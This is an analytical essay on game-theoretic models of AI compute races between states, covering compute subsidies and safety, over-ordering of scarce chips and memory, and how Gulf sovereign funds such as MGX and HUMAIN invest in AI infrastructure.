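Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which nonbinding messages affect whether governments build, even though every government wants its rival to hold back and so has a reason to claim peaceful intentions. Governments that are moderately inclined to build send a tough message, while the most peaceful and the most aggressive both send a friendly one. If both messages are tough, neither side builds, because an aggressive government would have sent a friendly message. If one is tough and the other friendly, both build. If both are friendly, peaceful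 governments hold back and aggressive ones build.

This works because moderately inclined governments most want to know what the other side will do, and the tough message lets them find out. Once they have identified themselves, doubt can no longer spread through them from aggressive governments to peaceful ones. If aggressive governments are rare enough, the chance of a race falls from 100% to almost zero. But peaceful governments run a real risk of being deceived. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 without intending to keep it. Governments also might not settle on this equilibrium, since they could ignore all messages instead. This kind of talk works only in a trust game.

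Toughness can also deter a rival. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that one side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, and discourages it otherwise. A state that wants to avoid a race therefore has to know which case applies before it decides whether to reassure or threaten its rival.

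A rival may also worry less about losing the race than about what the winner will do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state trying to convince its rival that it would not use a decisive advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. If the rival doesn't believe this, it may attack before the leader is ready. The leader can make its promise more credible by accepting disadvantages, for example by making commitments that would hurt it to break.

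### Which game fits which states?

American politicians from both parties talk as if they want a lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Republican Senator Ted Cruz as saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell as saying "we want to win against China". Taken literally, these statements suggest a prisoner's dilemma, but a politician who mainly feared a Chinese lead would probably say the same things, and so might one who wanted lighter regulation at home.

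Which game the United States and China are playing probably depends on how seriously their leaders take the shared danger. If they think a race carries a sizeable risk of a disaster worse than defeat, the game is a trust game or better in most of the models above. If they dismiss the danger, they face a prisoner's dilemma or may even prefer to race. Each government's belief about the danger can shape its spending even if the belief is wrong.

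The danger matters much less for most other states. Two Gulf neighbours competing to host data centres don't put each other at risk of an AI catastrophe, so c is close to zero. They could still be in a trust game, but only if each fears losing the industry more than it wants to win it. Otherwise they need a binding agreement on subsidies.

### When does more compute mean more danger?

All these models treat faster AI development as the source of the danger, and compute is only a partial proxy for that. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) use compute as a proxy mainly because it is central to AI progress and because a developer can respond to a price change more easily by buying chips than by hiring researchers. They also chose a single input to keep the model simple, and they note that adding compute without adding data is inefficient.

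In their model, performance rises more slowly than compute, and a state's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If performance grows with the square root of compute, one of the values they use, a state with seven times its rival's compute has only about 2.6 times the performance. Its chance of winning is then 73%, compared with 88% if performance were proportional to compute, so counting chips would exaggerate the leader's advantage.

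Compute is a fair stand-in where developers use it to train frontier models or do AI research, and where a lack of chips slows them down. This describes the largest American and Chinese companies fairly well, but not a 100-megawatt site that runs existing models for hospitals and tax offices. A large Gulf campus could fit either case, depending on whether its customers train frontier models there or only serve users.

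When compute adds to a shared danger, the gap widens between what states build and what would be best for them jointly. In the previous section's model, each of two states built 14 units when the joint optimum was 11. Suppose that every unit also adds a risk that lowers each state's payoff by 2. A unit's direct value to its builder falls from 10 to 8, and its effect on the rival changes from a gain of 1 to a loss of 1. Each state then builds 12 units, but the joint optimum falls to 7. The danger leads both states to build somewhat less, but they still build far too much because neither counts the risk it imposes on the other.

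### Do compute subsidies make the race more dangerous?

A compute subsidy does not always increase the danger, because developers can also use cheaper compute to do more safety work. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer divides its compute between safety and performance. The parameter θ measures how strongly the two conflict, so that a 1% rise in performance lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by about θ%. For two identical developers whose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute devoted to them, cheaper compute makes disaster less likely when θ is below 1 and more likely when it is above 1.

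Suppose a developer's odds of avoiding disaster are 9 to 1, or 90%, and it then doubles its compute for both purposes. Its odds improve to 10.7 to 1 (91.5%) if θ = 0.5, but worsen to 7.6 to 1 (88.3%) if θ = 1.5. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite one study in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, but that is weak evidence about whether developers could control a much more capable system.

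Unless θ is low, a modest subsidy for only one developer raises the danger by intensifying the competition. A huge subsidy lowers it, because the rival can no longer keep up and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. This assumes the prize for winning is fixed. If more advanced AI is valuable in itself, even an unchallenged leader has a reason to hurry.

A government that subsidises the more cautious developer can make a disaster more likely. If one developer considers a disaster twice as bad as its rival does, helping the less cautious one is often safer, because a careless developer that falls behind will cut more corners to catch up than a cautious one would. Helping the developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve reliably reduces the risk only if its rival thinks safety is very easy, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues reached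 these results by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, so there could be exceptions among the values they didn't test.

Real governments usually subsidise compute to help their own side win, whereas the government in the model sets prices to make everyone safer. If two rival governments both subsidise compute, they may make it cheaper for everyone without changing the lead. Whether that makes the world safer or more dangerous depends on θ, which neither government chose or can measure.

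## Why do governments build early and order more than they need?

A state that builds first may keep a rival out of the market. If it waits, it may lose its place or its share of a limited supply of chips.

### Can a state keep a rival out by building first?

In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, Spence (1977) argued that an established company can deter newcomers by holding enough capacity to make their entry unprofitable. This works partly because the company can't undo the investment, so it has little reason to leave.

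The same could happen between two neighbouring states that want to sell computing to the region. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year, of which only $0.9 billion goes to running it. The rents below are invented.

| Gigawatts running in the region | Yearly rent per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| 1 | $16 billion |
| 2 | $10 billion |
| 3 | $7 billion |

If state A builds one gigawatt, state B can add another, and each makes $1.5 billion a year. If A builds two before B starts, B stays out, because a third gigawatt would push the rent down to $7 billion and B would lose $1.5 billion a year. A then makes $3 billion, twice what it would make by sharing the market. Without a rival, A would have built only one gigawatt and made $7.5 billion, so it builds the second only to deter B.

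This works only if B believes that A would keep both gigawatts running after B entered. A would do so, because running both would earn it $12.2 billion a year after running costs, compared with $9.1 billion if it closed one. But if A could return the hardware and stop paying for it, closing one would be the better choice, and B could safely enter.

Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, examined how an established company's decisions affect what a newcomer expects to face. In Spence's model, a company could deter rivals with idle capacity. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* explain that Dixit traced this result to a threat the company would not want to carry out. In Dixit's own model, capacity deters rivals because the company that owns it will use it.

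Idle capacity can, however, deter rivals when demand is growing, as Robles (2000) shows in *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity*. A half-empty data centre might therefore discourage a rival in a fast-growing market, but it is poor evidence of a clever strategy anywhere else.

Both neighbours want to be first, so both have a reason to build before customers arrive. In this example, though, the region gets two gigawatts whether or not A deters B, so deterrence only affects who owns the capacity.

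The argument also assumes that B cares about profit. A government that wants a data centre for prestige, or to protect itself against being cut off, may build one no matter how low the rent falls. Even among companies, studies of real industries give only mixed support for the idea that excess capacity keeps rivals out.

### How long does the deterrent last?

Eaton and Lipsey (1980) argue in *Exit Barriers are Entry Barriers* that capital is a good barrier only if it is durable, and chips are not durable. In the example above, B stays out of the market because it cannot supply a gigawatt's worth of computing for less than $7 billion a year. Servers make up 60% of that cost, and if their performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, B's cost will fall below $7 billion in less than eleven months. B can then enter at a profit if rents haven't changed.

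A could restore the deterrent by replacing its chips before they wear out. Eaton and Lipsey find that companies defending a market may replace capital sooner than would minimise their costs. For a state, this would mean buying new chips every year or two to keep its lead.

Land, grid connections and power plants last for decades and take a long time to secure or build. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere and colleagues, 2000) finds that building time itself deters. A state with a powered site can install the latest chips within months, while a rival without one may wait years for electricity. A state that wants a lasting advantage should therefore secure the site and power first and buy most of the chips later.

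But this advantage doesn't take anything away from the rival. An Emirati grid connection doesn't affect the Saudi grid, and Saudi Arabia can build connections of its own. States compete more directly for equipment such as gas turbines, because a few manufacturers supply the whole world.

### When should a state wait?

If chips are getting cheaper, a state can save money by waiting. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement, chips that cost $10 billion today would cost about $6.7 billion in a year. If using them during that year would be worth $2 billion to the state, waiting saves $3.3 billion and gives up $2 billion, for a net gain of $1.3 billion. Waiting is worth more if the state is unsure that it needs the chips. A one-in-four chance of discovering that it doesn't would raise the gain to about $3 billion, ignoring any resale value.

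Having a rival can reverse a state's decision. Suppose a large AI developer will put its regional headquarters, worth $4 billion to the host, in whichever of two states buys chips first. If both buy at the same time, each has an even chance of getting it. Assume again that each state is sure it needs the chips. The payoffs below are in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B waits | B buys now |
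|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 2, 2 | 0, 2.7 |
| **A buys now** | 2.7, 0 | 0.7, 0.7 |

Each state does better by buying now, whatever the other does, so both buy now. Each gives up the $1.3 billion it could have gained by waiting, and neither improves its chance of getting the headquarters. This is a prisoner's dilemma over when to buy, even though both states eventually buy exactly the chips they need. It arises whenever the headquarters is worth more than $2.6 billion, twice the gain from waiting.

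A state can also have good reasons to buy early even if it has no rival. If chips that cost $8 billion today were going to cost $12 billion next year instead of falling to $6.7 billion, waiting would cost the state $4 billion. A government that expects tighter American export controls has a similar reason to import chips while it can. An early purchase is evidence of a race only if the buyer would have gained by waiting in a world without rivals.

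### Would states deploy AI at an expected loss?

The most pessimistic account of early action comes from a paper first released in December 2025. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that could each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it is known to be safe. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the first state gains V, while the other gets nothing. Otherwise both states lose D. The expected payoffs are

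First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
Second: −(1 − π)D

With V at $200 billion, D at $1,000 billion, I at $100 billion and an 80% chance of safety, the state that deploys first can expect to lose $140 billion and its rival $200 billion. Each state therefore expects to lose less by deploying first than by letting its rival do so. If D doubles, the expected losses grow to $340 billion and $400 billion. The gap is still $60 billion, so a worse catastrophe does not discourage the race.

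With these numbers, going first is better than going second once V exceeds $125 billion, but it brings an expected gain only if V exceeds $375 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A planner who counted both states' losses would wait until V reached $625 billion.

The calculation leaves out the case where neither state deploys. Both would then get zero, which is much better than losing $140 billion. A state that expects its rival to wait should therefore wait too, so this is a trust game with a good outcome as well as a bad one. Tan answers that the race is already under way, so each side should assume the other will deploy. That may be true, but it depends on what governments expect of each other, and reassurance could change those expectations.

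The result also depends on the second state getting almost nothing. If the second state kept 40% of the value, neither state would gain by deploying first until V reached the planner's $625 billion. Tan accepts that sharing the prize would help. Another assumption is that the AGI is equally likely to be safe whoever deploys it. A government that believes its own version is safer has even more reason to hurry.

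Tan considers the model consistent with how the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025. But governments that thought the danger was small, or expected large profits, would have accelerated too.

The model is about deploying AGI, not buying chips. Buying chips does not in itself expose anyone to catastrophe, and the suicide region disappears if D is zero. But building early could make early deployment more tempting. If the cost I includes data centres and a state has already spent $80 billion of the $100 billion, only $20 billion remains. Deploying first then beats deploying second once V exceeds $25 billion, instead of $125 billion.

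### Why do buyers inflate their orders?

When suppliers ration a product, buyers may order more than they want. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, model a manufacturer that may not make enough for all its retailers. If it falls short, it divides its supply in proportion to their orders. They prove that every retailer orders more than it would if supply were certain.

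Their model might be applied to two states that each need 100,000 chips. There is an even chance that the supplier will have only 120,000 to share between them. Otherwise, it will fill both orders. Being one chip short is five times as bad for a state as having one too many. If A orders 150,000 and B orders 100,000, a shortage leaves A with 72,000 chips and B with 48,000. B therefore has a reason to raise its order too, and the only equilibrium is for both to order 150,000.

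| | Each receives in a shortage | Each receives if supply is ample |
|---|---|---|
| Both order 100,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Both order 150,000 | 60,000 | 150,000 |

If two states each need 100,000 chips but order 150,000, the extra orders cancel out in a shortage, and neither state gets a larger share. If supply is ample, each is left with 50,000 chips it doesn't need. In either case, the supplier receives orders for 300,000 chips when the real need is 200,000, and may build factories to fill them. If buyers could cancel surplus orders for free, nothing would limit how much they ordered.

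Buyers in the chip industry have over-ordered before. *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply* describes how orders for memory chips soared after shortages in the 1980s, and how Apple's customers regularly cancelled inflated orders once scarce products became available. After a shortage of LaserJet printers, Hewlett-Packard lost millions of dollars on capacity and stock it didn't need.

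The effect may be modest, however. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* studied 1,370 days of transactions in a supply chain with 73 stores. When the supplier ran low, the stores rushed to stock up. This increased the measured gap between the variability of shipments and that of sales by 6% to 19%, so most of the gap had other causes.

Lee and colleagues suggest sharing out scarce goods by past sales instead of current orders, as General Motors did with its dealers. For AI chips, this would favour the big American cloud companies and give very little to a state that had just started buying. They also suggest making orders harder to cancel. *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged* (Faisal, 2026) cites unconfirmed reports that TSMC has set credit limits and may ask some customers to pay in advance to keep their share of its capacity. Prepayment makes padding an order expensive, but it also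 favours buyers with plenty of cash, such as Gulf sovereign funds.

### How scarce are chips, memory and power?

The shortage in late 2026 is real and is worst in memory. TSMC's production is also at its limit. Shilov (2026) reports in *'Remember his face'* that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, blamed a lack of chipmaking tools in front of the heads of three toolmakers. In *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, Chen (2026) described shortages in July in both making and packaging the most advanced chips.

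AI servers need large amounts of DRAM, a computer's working memory, including a stacked form called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the AI chip. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the contract price of one common DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 eleven months later. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, said even buyers with contracts were not getting enough. *2027全年記憶體產能提前售罄 買家「祕而不宣」只怕買不夠* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that by August the three main manufacturers had already sold all the DRAM and HBM they could make in 2027.

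HBM prices are likely to rise further. TrendForce forecasts that they will more than double in 2027 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). Team Group expects the shortage to end in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, while the manufacturer SK Hynix gives a date of 2030.

Power is harder to compare, because each country has its own grid and connections have no world price. Sean (2026), in *TSMC's record October*, points out that chipmakers get paid when they ship, while buyers earn nothing until their data halls have electricity, which lags behind chip deliveries. Some buyers may therefore own scarce chips that they can't yet switch on. At the usual rate of improvement, the cost of matching $1 billion of chips falls by about $180 million in six months, whether or not the chips are in use.

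### What does extra state demand do when supply is fixed?

If suppliers can't make more chips, a government that buys more must outbid somebody else. *The Power Game* (2026) models this for AI developers, but the arithmetic also works for states. There is a fixed amount of compute, Q. Racing buyers take T of it, and ordinary users spend a fixed sum, W, on the rest. The rental price is then

W/(Q − T)

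With 100 units of compute and $80 billion a year from ordinary users, the outcomes are as follows.

| Racing buyers take | Price per unit | Racing buyers spend | Left for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | $1 billion | $20 billion | 80 units |
| 60 units | $2 billion | $120 billion | 40 units |

The racing buyers spend six times as much money to get three times as much compute, and the world's total supply does not grow. Most of the extra spending goes to whoever owns or makes the scarce hardware. Sean (2026), in *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin*, reports that Micron, an American memory manufacturer, keeps 87 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs.

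A race under these conditions hurts the states that are buying but doesn't necessarily waste resources worldwide. If Saudi Arabia pays more for memory, South Korea, home to two of the largest manufacturers, may gain what Saudi Arabia loses. A country that both buys AI servers and makes their components could gain more than it loses. Waste occurs when chips go to the wrong places, for example when a government outbids a company that would have used them more.

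Real supply can grow somewhat. TSMC's revenue in October 2026 was nearly 60% higher than a year earlier, though some of that may reflect higher prices. Manufacturers have also shifted production from ordinary memory to HBM, which uses three to four times as much silicon. This leaves less ordinary memory for phone makers and other buyers. Herbst cites a forecast that smartphone shipments will fall by 16.7% in 2026.

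Governments probably cause only a small part of this pressure, since they account for at most about a fifth of compute spending. Their influence could be larger in smaller markets, such as the supply of chips that American licences allow into the Gulf.

### Do governments reserve chips or power before they need them?

There is little evidence of governments ordering more than they need, and the clearest cases of stockpiling involve companies. Apacer, a Taiwanese memory-module maker, had stockpiled $383 million of memory by July 2026 and was raising another $124 million to secure more (Uko, 2026, *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*). Governments seldom publish their chip orders, and many sovereign projects buy through a foreign partner, so excess orders would be hard to spot.

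Land and power provide a better example. The UAE's planned campus near Abu Dhabi is five times the size of the one cluster announced for it. The extra capacity could be an attempt to claim a leading position early, or it could be sensible planning, because reserving land costs little and the state can delay buying chips for the later phases.

The case that governments inflate chip orders rests mostly on theory and on how companies behave. When suppliers ration by order size, governments have the same incentive as companies to over-order. That incentive may be stronger for governments if officials get more blame for a shortage than for a surplus.

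### Were the early buyers right?

Buying memory in late 2025 now looks wise. At the contract prices above, $100 million of DRAM bought in October 2025 would have cost about $550 million eleven months later. This is a serious objection to the view that states are buying too soon, because a government that had waited for cheaper servers would have faced much higher memory prices.

Buying early was good for the buyer, but that doesn't show that the rush was good for buyers as a group. When supply is limited, one buyer's early order leaves less for the others. The rush also raises prices, which makes each early purchase look prudent. In the model with two states and 120,000 chips, a state that had ordered only what it needed would have regretted it in a shortage, yet both states would have been at least as well off if neither had padded its order.

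Firm orders also don't prove that buyers need everything they have ordered. Faisal reports that Cliff Hou, a TSMC executive, said in November 2026 that customers had not changed their AI chip orders. But buyers who had ordered more than they needed would also keep their orders for as long as the shortage lasted. The high rents for older AI chips are stronger evidence of real need, because customers are paying for machines they can use now, though some may be renting more than they need in case they can't get enough later.

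Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new memory factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and has warned that past memory booms ended when new supply arrived. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. If buyers cancel orders on a large scale once supply catches up, much of the demand of 2026 will turn out to have been insurance against the shortage. Governments that filled their data centres at 2026 prices would then have to compete with newcomers who paid far less.

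## Do sovereign funds race in the same way as governments?

Governments can leave much of their AI spending to a sovereign fund, and in the Gulf they often do. A ministry spends its budget on something the country needs, while a fund also has capital to manage and can buy part of a data centre in Texas as easily as it can build one at home. When a neighbouring country announces a new data centre campus, the fund can build one too, or it can buy shares in companies that will profit whichever country hosts the campuses.

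### What makes a fund accept a losing project?

Suppose a fund scores each project by

R + wS

Here R is how much more the project earns than the same money would in other investments of similar risk. S is the benefit to the country that never reaches the fund's accounts, such as protection against being cut off, and w is the weight the fund gives to that benefit. The weight is zero for a private investor and would be one for a ministry that served the whole country.

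Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will bring in $9 billion in today's money, so R is minus $1 billion and a private investor refuses. If S is $3 billion, a fund with a weight of 0.5 scores the project at plus $0.5 billion and builds it, as would a fund with any weight above one third.

If the strategic benefit is real, the fund is right to build, because the country gains $2 billion overall. This becomes a problem when most of S comes from being ahead of a neighbour. Suppose $0.5 billion of S is useful whatever the neighbour does, and the other $2.5 billion is the value of a lead, with the neighbour losing the same amount. The table shows the two countries' gains or losses in billions of dollars, with A's result first.

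| | B's fund refuses | B's fund builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A's fund refuses** | 0, 0 | −2.5, 2 |
| **A's fund builds** | 2, −2.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Two funds with weights above one third will both build, leaving each country $0.5 billion worse off than if neither had. If both funds cared only about returns, neither would build, so a purely commercial mandate could act as a restraint, but only if both neighbours adopt it. A country that adopted it alone would lose $2.5 billion.

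Stakes abroad offer a different mix of R and S. They can earn a normal return, and the strategic benefit comes from goodwill and access rather than from machines at home. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes the UAE's investments in American firms as a form of "geopolitical insurance".

### Who stops a bad project?

S has no market price, so a manager can justify almost any loss by estimating S generously. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" for firms that expect the state to cover their losses, and a fund backed by oil revenue can be in the same position.

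Suppose a fund has spent $6 billion on a $10 billion data centre when it learns that the finished centre will bring in only $7 billion. Finishing costs another $4 billion, so it is worth doing, even though the project as a whole loses $3 billion. A private developer that had run out of cash might have to sell or stop. The fund can always finish, and managers who know this have less reason to check their forecasts before they start.

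HUMAIN, the AI company that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) launched in 2025, has few outsiders to question its plans. PIF owns 51% of it and the state oil company Aramco owns the other 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The lender in those deals is another state body, the National Infrastructure Fund, whose chairman, a government minister, attended the signing with the governor of PIF. A commercial bank might have made the same loans, but only if it believed in R.

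Abu Dhabi's MGX closed its first fund with $49 billion of commitments, $4 billion above target, partly from outside investors. The emirate had not relied on outsiders in this way before (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). The investors include foreign pension funds, which gain nothing from Abu Dhabi's prestige and should resist paying for it. But they also include other Gulf states' funds (卜, *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*), which may have strategic aims of their own.

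### What happens when funds want the same deals?

When funds compete for shares, they can bid the price up until it cancels the strategic benefit of owning them. If a stake is worth $5 billion as an investment and two funds would each pay $1 billion extra for the access it brings, the price can rise to $6 billion. The extra $1 billion goes to the seller, and if the seller is an AI company issuing new shares, it can spend the money on chips. Rivalry between Gulf funds can therefore speed up a race between companies in California.

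The Gulf funds have wanted stakes in the same companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the Qatari and Omani state funds invested in Elon Musk's xAI in December 2024. HUMAIN put $3 billion into xAI's $20 billion round of February 2026, which MGX also joined. xAI then merged with SpaceX, and HUMAIN's holding became SpaceX shares. In November 2026, Lee reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026) that funds in the region were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

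The funds seem driven more by a fear of being left out than by a wish to outbid each other, since rounds of this size have room for several funds. There is little sign yet that they overpaid. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX co-led a round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion and joined a later one at $965 billion. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, MGX put its unrealised gain at about $20 billion. At Epoch AI's figure for the typical cost, that would pay for half a gigawatt of data centres, though the gain could shrink before MGX sells.

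### Does owning several rivals soften the race?

A fund that owns parts of competing companies gains little when one takes business from another. Suppose it owns 2% of each of two AI developers, and the first spends $4 billion on computing capacity that takes $5 billion of profit from the second. The first developer's shareholders gain $1 billion in total. The fund gains $20 million on that stake but loses $100 million on the other, so it would have preferred that the first developer not spend the money.

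Economists call this common ownership and worry mainly that it might weaken competition, though its effect on prices remains disputed. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu estimated in 2018 that large investors' holdings in competing airlines had raised American air fares by 3% to 7% on the average route. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone re-examined the evidence in 2022 and attributed the pattern to the airlines' market shares rather than their ownership.

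Weaker competition could be an advantage in a compute race. In the Tullock contest described earlier, two rivals competing for a $100 billion prize spend $25 billion each. If the managers of each company counted a dollar of the rival's profit as 20 cents of their own, winning would be worth only $80 billion to them, and each would spend $20 billion.

MGX's portfolio fits the first half of this theory well. It has backed three developers that compete directly, along with companies that supply them.

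| Holding | MGX's involvement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Co-led a $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment |
| Anthropic | Co-led a $30 billion round, joined a $65 billion round and bought more at the stock market listing |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Joined a $20 billion round; also invested in SpaceX |
| Databricks | Co-led one round and joined a later $5 billion one |
| Aligned Data Centers | Bought with partners, who then committed another $5 billion |
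| Khazna | Invested in the company that is building Stargate UAE |

The table draws on Varghese and on accounts of MGX's board meetings from Sharjah 24 (2026), Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026) and Aletihad.

The theory also requires shareholders to influence how hard companies compete, and there is no sign that MGX has asked any company to slow down. Its money helps all three developers build more, and MGX said that the Anthropic funding would expand computing capacity for Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

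MGX can also profit from the race because it owns part of the supply of computing capacity. In the example above, the fund lost $80 million when one developer spent $4 billion to beat the other. If the fund also owned 20% of the landlord that rented out the new capacity, and the landlord made $500 million from the deal, the fund would gain $100 million and come out $20 million ahead. At an MGX board meeting in October 2026, directors noted that SpaceX's revenue from leasing computing capacity was growing faster. An owner of both developers and data centres may care little which developer wins but still want all of them to keep spending.

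Shared ownership also does little to ease the rivalry between Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. PIF and Aramco own all of HUMAIN, so MGX gets no direct share of its profits. The Gulf funds' stakes in SpaceX give them a shared interest in an American company's success, but each still wants the data centres in its own country. They could soften the rivalry by buying into each other's campuses.

### What has Abu Dhabi built?

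Abu Dhabi created the investment fund MGX in response to ChatGPT. Officials conceived it in 2023, shortly after the chatbot's release, and it aims to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and controls G42, the company leading the five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. Because he holds all three roles, outsiders can hardly tell how much of an investment is meant to earn a return and how much is meant to serve strategic aims.

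The campus came out of a May 2025 agreement with the United States. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to American chips. The agreement reportedly allows imports of 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. A gigawatt of data centre capacity holds about 500,000 chips, so the full quota would fill about one gigawatt a year, and G42's share about 200 megawatts.

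The Edge Singapore reports that the Commerce Department took months to approve the sale of tens of thousands of chips to G42 in late 2025, and the first batch did not arrive until May 2026. Two months later the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE government and certain companies could import AI chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI among the American firms that benefit.

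This permission covers only two Emirati companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau extends it, according to the law firm Steptoe. MGX still needs licences, though the bureau has promised to view its applications favourably. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the deal, saying that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a crypto company tied to President Trump, and citing reports that technology might leak to China. A different administration could decline to extend the approval.

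The UAE has promised to match its construction at home with investment in AI infrastructure in the United States. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in a statement carried by TradeArabia that the company would keep matching "what we build in the UAE". A fund can keep such a promise more cheaply than a ministry. The matching costs the UAE nothing in the long run if the American sites earn a normal return, but if they earn $1 billion less than the money would have made elsewhere, the UAE is in effect paying $1 billion for its chip supply.

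OpenAI and Oracle are to run the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, so the project already has customers, though little of its capacity is ready. Its first 200 megawatts are in testing. Khazna is also about to hand over a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, another emirate, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026). The remaining four gigawatts are less certain and would strain the grid. Zanon points out in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

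G42 and MGX are also building abroad. In February 2026 G42 agreed to set up a supercomputer in India using Emirati money and American chips, under Indian rules on where the data may go. In France, MGX plans a venture of up to three gigawatts with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral, which will get priority access. Neither project gives the UAE more compute under its own jurisdiction. Joshi sees the Indian deal as a foothold in one of the world's largest digital markets, which is as much a commercial aim as a strategic one.

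### How far has Saudi Arabia got?

HUMAIN aims to have three gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, which would cost about $114 billion at Epoch AI's figure for the typical cost per gigawatt. Aramco's purchase of its stake in HUMAIN came with 9.9 billion riyals (about $2.6 billion) for future investments. In January 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund outlined up to $1.2 billion in loans, and it signed $667 million of that in November. The known funding, including the full $1.2 billion in loans, would cover a little over 3% of the cost.

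The November loans were well designed. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) breaks them down into $293 million for chips that would draw about 25 megawatts and $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve up to a gigawatt. The power loan is about 1% of the cost of a full gigawatt site, and HUMAIN can delay buying most of the chips until it has customers. A fund trying to match its neighbour's headline figure would probably have bought more chips.

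HUMAIN and its partner DataVolt have started work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, part of the Neom development on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The Dutch cloud company Nebius became the campus's first customer in October, when it signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts. Operations are due to start in the last quarter of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

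HUMAIN also plans to add up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports about 27,000 chips, with installation due to begin in late 2026. HUMAIN has also invited bids for a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, a contract that MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) values at an estimated $1 billion.

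| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | 5 GW campus | 3 GW by 2030 |
| American chip approvals | Licence-free for G42 and Core42 until April 2027 | Up to 35,000 chips in the approval it shared with the UAE; licences still needed |
| Progress on new sites | 200 MW in testing, 100 MW near handover | First 100 MW at Oxagon under construction |
| Main customers | OpenAI and Oracle, for the first gigawatt | Nebius (50 MW, preliminary) and an unnamed American company (50 MW) |

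The two Saudi customers account for about 100 megawatts, or 3% of the goal. This may mean demand is weak, but HUMAIN has so far committed little money to capacity that no customer has requested. Its $3 billion purchase of xAI shares was larger than the new money that came with Aramco's stake.

### What about Qatar and Kuwait?

Qatar and Kuwait have mostly acted as investors. Besides its xAI stake, the Qatar Investment Authority owns Qai, a national AI company. In December 2025, Qai announced a joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield that plans to spend $20 billion on data centres in Qatar and abroad. In 2025, the Kuwait Investment Authority joined an infrastructure partnership whose founders include BlackRock, Microsoft and MGX, so Kuwait and Abu Dhabi now share an interest in some data centres.

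Neither country appears to have chip approvals or a site under construction on the scale of Abu Dhabi's, though their funds are large enough to pay for one. Wanting to keep up with their neighbours does not seem to have been enough to make them build, which counts against the idea that every rich Gulf state is bound to join the race.
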